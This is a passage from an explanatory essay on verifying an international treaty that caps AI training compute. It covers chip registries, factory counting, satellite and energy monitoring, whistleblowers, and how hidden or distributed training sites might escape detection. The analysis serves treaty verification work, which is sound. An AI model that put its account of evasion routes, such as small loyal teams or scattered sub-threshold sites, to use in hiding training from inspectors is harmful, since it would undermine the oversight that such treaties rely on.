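and a training run of 10^26 operations would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 19 days. If the chips were scattered and worked only a quarter as efficiently, it would take 75 days. For comparison, leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 90 to 100 days. The missing 1% would have about 20 times as much computing power as that cluster.

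A registry that is 99% complete is therefore not nearly good enough. How complete it has to be depends on how long a cheat is willing to wait. Rahman estimates that at today's pace a training run longer than about four and a half months isn't worthwhile, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. A treaty that slowed those improvements might raise the limit to about two years. To make a run of 10^26 operations take at least that long, the registry could omit no more than about 1,760 of the 6.89 million chips, or one in 3,900.

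Even that may be too lenient. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan added that many took far fewer, IT之家 reported. The 68,900 missing chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in less than two days, and the two-year allowance for a run of that size would fall to 176 chips.

Better algorithms would keep reducing the allowance. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^24, and the registry could omit only 65 chips, fewer than in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A registry of millions of chips is unlikely to be that accurate.

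These figures cover only the final training run. A secret project would also need chips for experiments and for running the model afterwards. Scher and Thiergart add that whoever has the most computing power can usually stay ahead, because better algorithms also help large fleets of chips. This is somewhat reassuring if the concern is a rival's relative position, but less so under a treaty, because the state that complies would not be using its larger fleet to compete.

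### Counting chips at the factory

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until destruction. If inspectors checked 12,000 random chips from the registry and found every one where it should be, they could use the 3/n rule for clean samples to rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 0.025% were missing. That is about 1,720 chips, roughly the two-year allowance for a run of 10^26 operations. Checking 12,000 chips seems manageable, particularly as a single large site may hold many of them.

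The registry also has to record what happens to broken chips, and inspectors would need to see the remains. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere.

A sample from the registry can't include chips that nobody registered, so inspectors need production records to find out how many chips should be registered. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the newest chips, so its sales records would provide another check. But an estimate that was wrong by 5% would leave about 345,000 of the 6.89 million chips unaccounted for, so inspectors would have to stay at the factories and count the chips as they came off the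 line.

Outside estimates of Chinese production are even less certain. Feith cites estimates of Huawei's 2026 output that range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The difference of 98,000 is enough, under the same assumptions, for a run of 10^26 operations in 13 days. An American government that relied on such estimates couldn't tell whether those chips existed, let alone where they were.

### Other ways to find hidden capacity

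The main methods, most of which Wasil and colleagues or Baker and colleagues describe, differ in how much cooperation they need:

| Method | What it could reveal | Access needed | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Registered chips that have moved or disappeared | Owners' records and visits to sampled chips | Chips that nobody registered |
| Factory inspections | How many AI chips a plant makes | Entry to the plant, ideally at all times | Undeclared factories |
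| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips at a suspect site | The host state's consent | Inspectors must know where to look |
| Satellites | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | None | Small or concealed sites |
| Energy monitoring | Large, unexplained electricity use | Grid data, from the host or from spying | Other industries use as much power |
| Customs and financial records | Unusual imports and purchases | The verifier's own records and its partners' | Chips made at home; shell companies |
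| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports by insiders | Safe, regular contact with staff | A small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies and slips | The host state's consent | People who lie well |
| Intelligence services | Messages, documents and human sources | None | Evidence that is hard to show to others |

Satellites and energy monitoring work best on large sites. If the 68,900 missing chips drew only as much power as H100s, a single site holding all of them would need more than 80 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide. If they were split among fourteen sites of about 5,000 chips, each site would need about 6 megawatts. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from them. Without that rate, a verifier can't tell how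 many sites it would have to inspect needlessly for each undeclared training site it found.

Inspections can settle whether a site is doing undeclared AI work once something has drawn attention to it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware would make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. That is plausible at sites the inspectors can enter. For other sites, a treaty would need challenge inspections at short notice, which governments have been reluctant to request under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The New START nuclear treaty instead made inspections routine, allowing the United States and Russia 18 a year each. Rahman points out that inspecting even one site in a scattered network could yield evidence that exposes the rest. But some training methods can continue after losing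 a few sites, so Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network.

Intelligence services don't need a state's permission to investigate it, and they have a good record in nuclear verification. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may not want to reveal how it obtained its evidence, and other treaty members may not believe an accusation they can't check. Smaller states would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

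### People who might talk

A large AI project involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose 300 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 95%. But if the state limits the project to 30 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance falls to 3%.

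Rewards can make people more willing to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million over its misuse of customers' money. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create a similar scheme for people who report violations of chip export rules.

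Money is much less useful if the employer is a government that can stop its staff from contacting anyone. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that verifiers regularly meet employees in person, with limits on what they may discuss. Verifiers could also use these meetings to interview employees and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

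### Smuggled, rented and older chips

A registry works best if all the states that hold many AI chips take part. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that smugglers were bringing chips into China. A smuggled chip won't appear in the records of the state that receives it, but the last legal owner's records should show that it is missing. Two rivals that compared their registries with those of the countries the chips passed through could detect smuggling that neither could detect alone. Customs records might also show a country importing far more chips than its declared data centres can hold.

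Rented chips present a different problem because they stay where the registry says they are, while a company in another country uses them over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in Congress in restricting this kind of access. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, and Ansari describes a proposal for them to issue a warning when a customer approaches a regulatory limit, without examining the customer's data. But a customer can divide the work among several companies, so somebody would have to combine their records. Those records would still not cover any country that hosted many chips but stayed outside the treaty.

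The registry would also have to include millions of chips that companies sold before the treaty, many of which lack the features needed to report their location. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), states would begin by locating and monitoring a very large share of existing chips. Each older chip matters less, since about seven A100s are needed to match one GB200. But Rahman warns that a developer could combine unregistered older chips with newer ones that inspectors already track, and so exceed a limit without the verifier noticing.

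Small sites are a further difficulty because any registry needs a minimum size to avoid covering every university laboratory. Rahman modelled training spread across many sites below the proposed minimum and concluded that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed compute limits this way, though at much greater cost than in one data centre. MIRI's draft treaty originally required developers to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI has since extended this to any group with more memory than 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that the change would force an evader to operate about five times as many sites to train an equally good model.

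Consumer hardware, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers, would be even harder to register, and monitoring it would intrude on ordinary people's privacy. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably detect an attempt to pool large numbers of these cards. Baker and colleagues agree that such a network would need many accomplices, but concede it would undermine methods that depend on tracking AI chips.

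### Would several methods fail together?

Since each method has gaps, Wasil and colleagues recommend combining them so that one method covers what another misses. Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The three layers that rely on equipment would deal with hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory, or by locking chips so that they cannot run forbidden work. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues treat satellites and inspections for hidden sites only as supplements, because a capable state could evade them.

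If the six layers were independent, even mediocre ones would together make a strong system. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a secret project, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time.

But one cause can defeat several layers. A factory that secretly made extra chips could leave them out of the registry and omit the lock. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips are only partly independent of the other layers, because inspectors must first find the factories and perhaps the older clusters.

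The three layers that rely on people are especially likely to fail together. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careless, and each layer has a 90% chance of detecting one. The other half use small, loyal teams, and each layer has only a 10% chance of detecting one. Each layer would then detect half of all projects. All three would miss 36% of projects, nearly all of them the careful ones, compared with 12.5% if the layers' failures were unrelated. A state prepared to break a treaty this important would probably be careful.

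Avoiding one detection method can increase the risk of being caught by another. A state might put a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, but Baker and colleagues point out that the state might then have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build such a facility, whose staff could reveal the project. Dividing a project among many small sites makes each harder to see from above, but requires more buildings, purchases and technicians.

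Researchers disagree about how much this helps against a state. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a scattered network could stay secret, because so many technicians would have to visit the sites. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but low against states. Rahman gives chip registries and challenge inspections a medium rating against states, and gives no measure a high one. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested the methods against a real attempt to hide AI chips.

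AI could weaken all three layers that rely on people. If AI systems take over most of the engineering, a secret project may need few people besides its leaders and those who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people it asked to do so would know about the violation and might report it.
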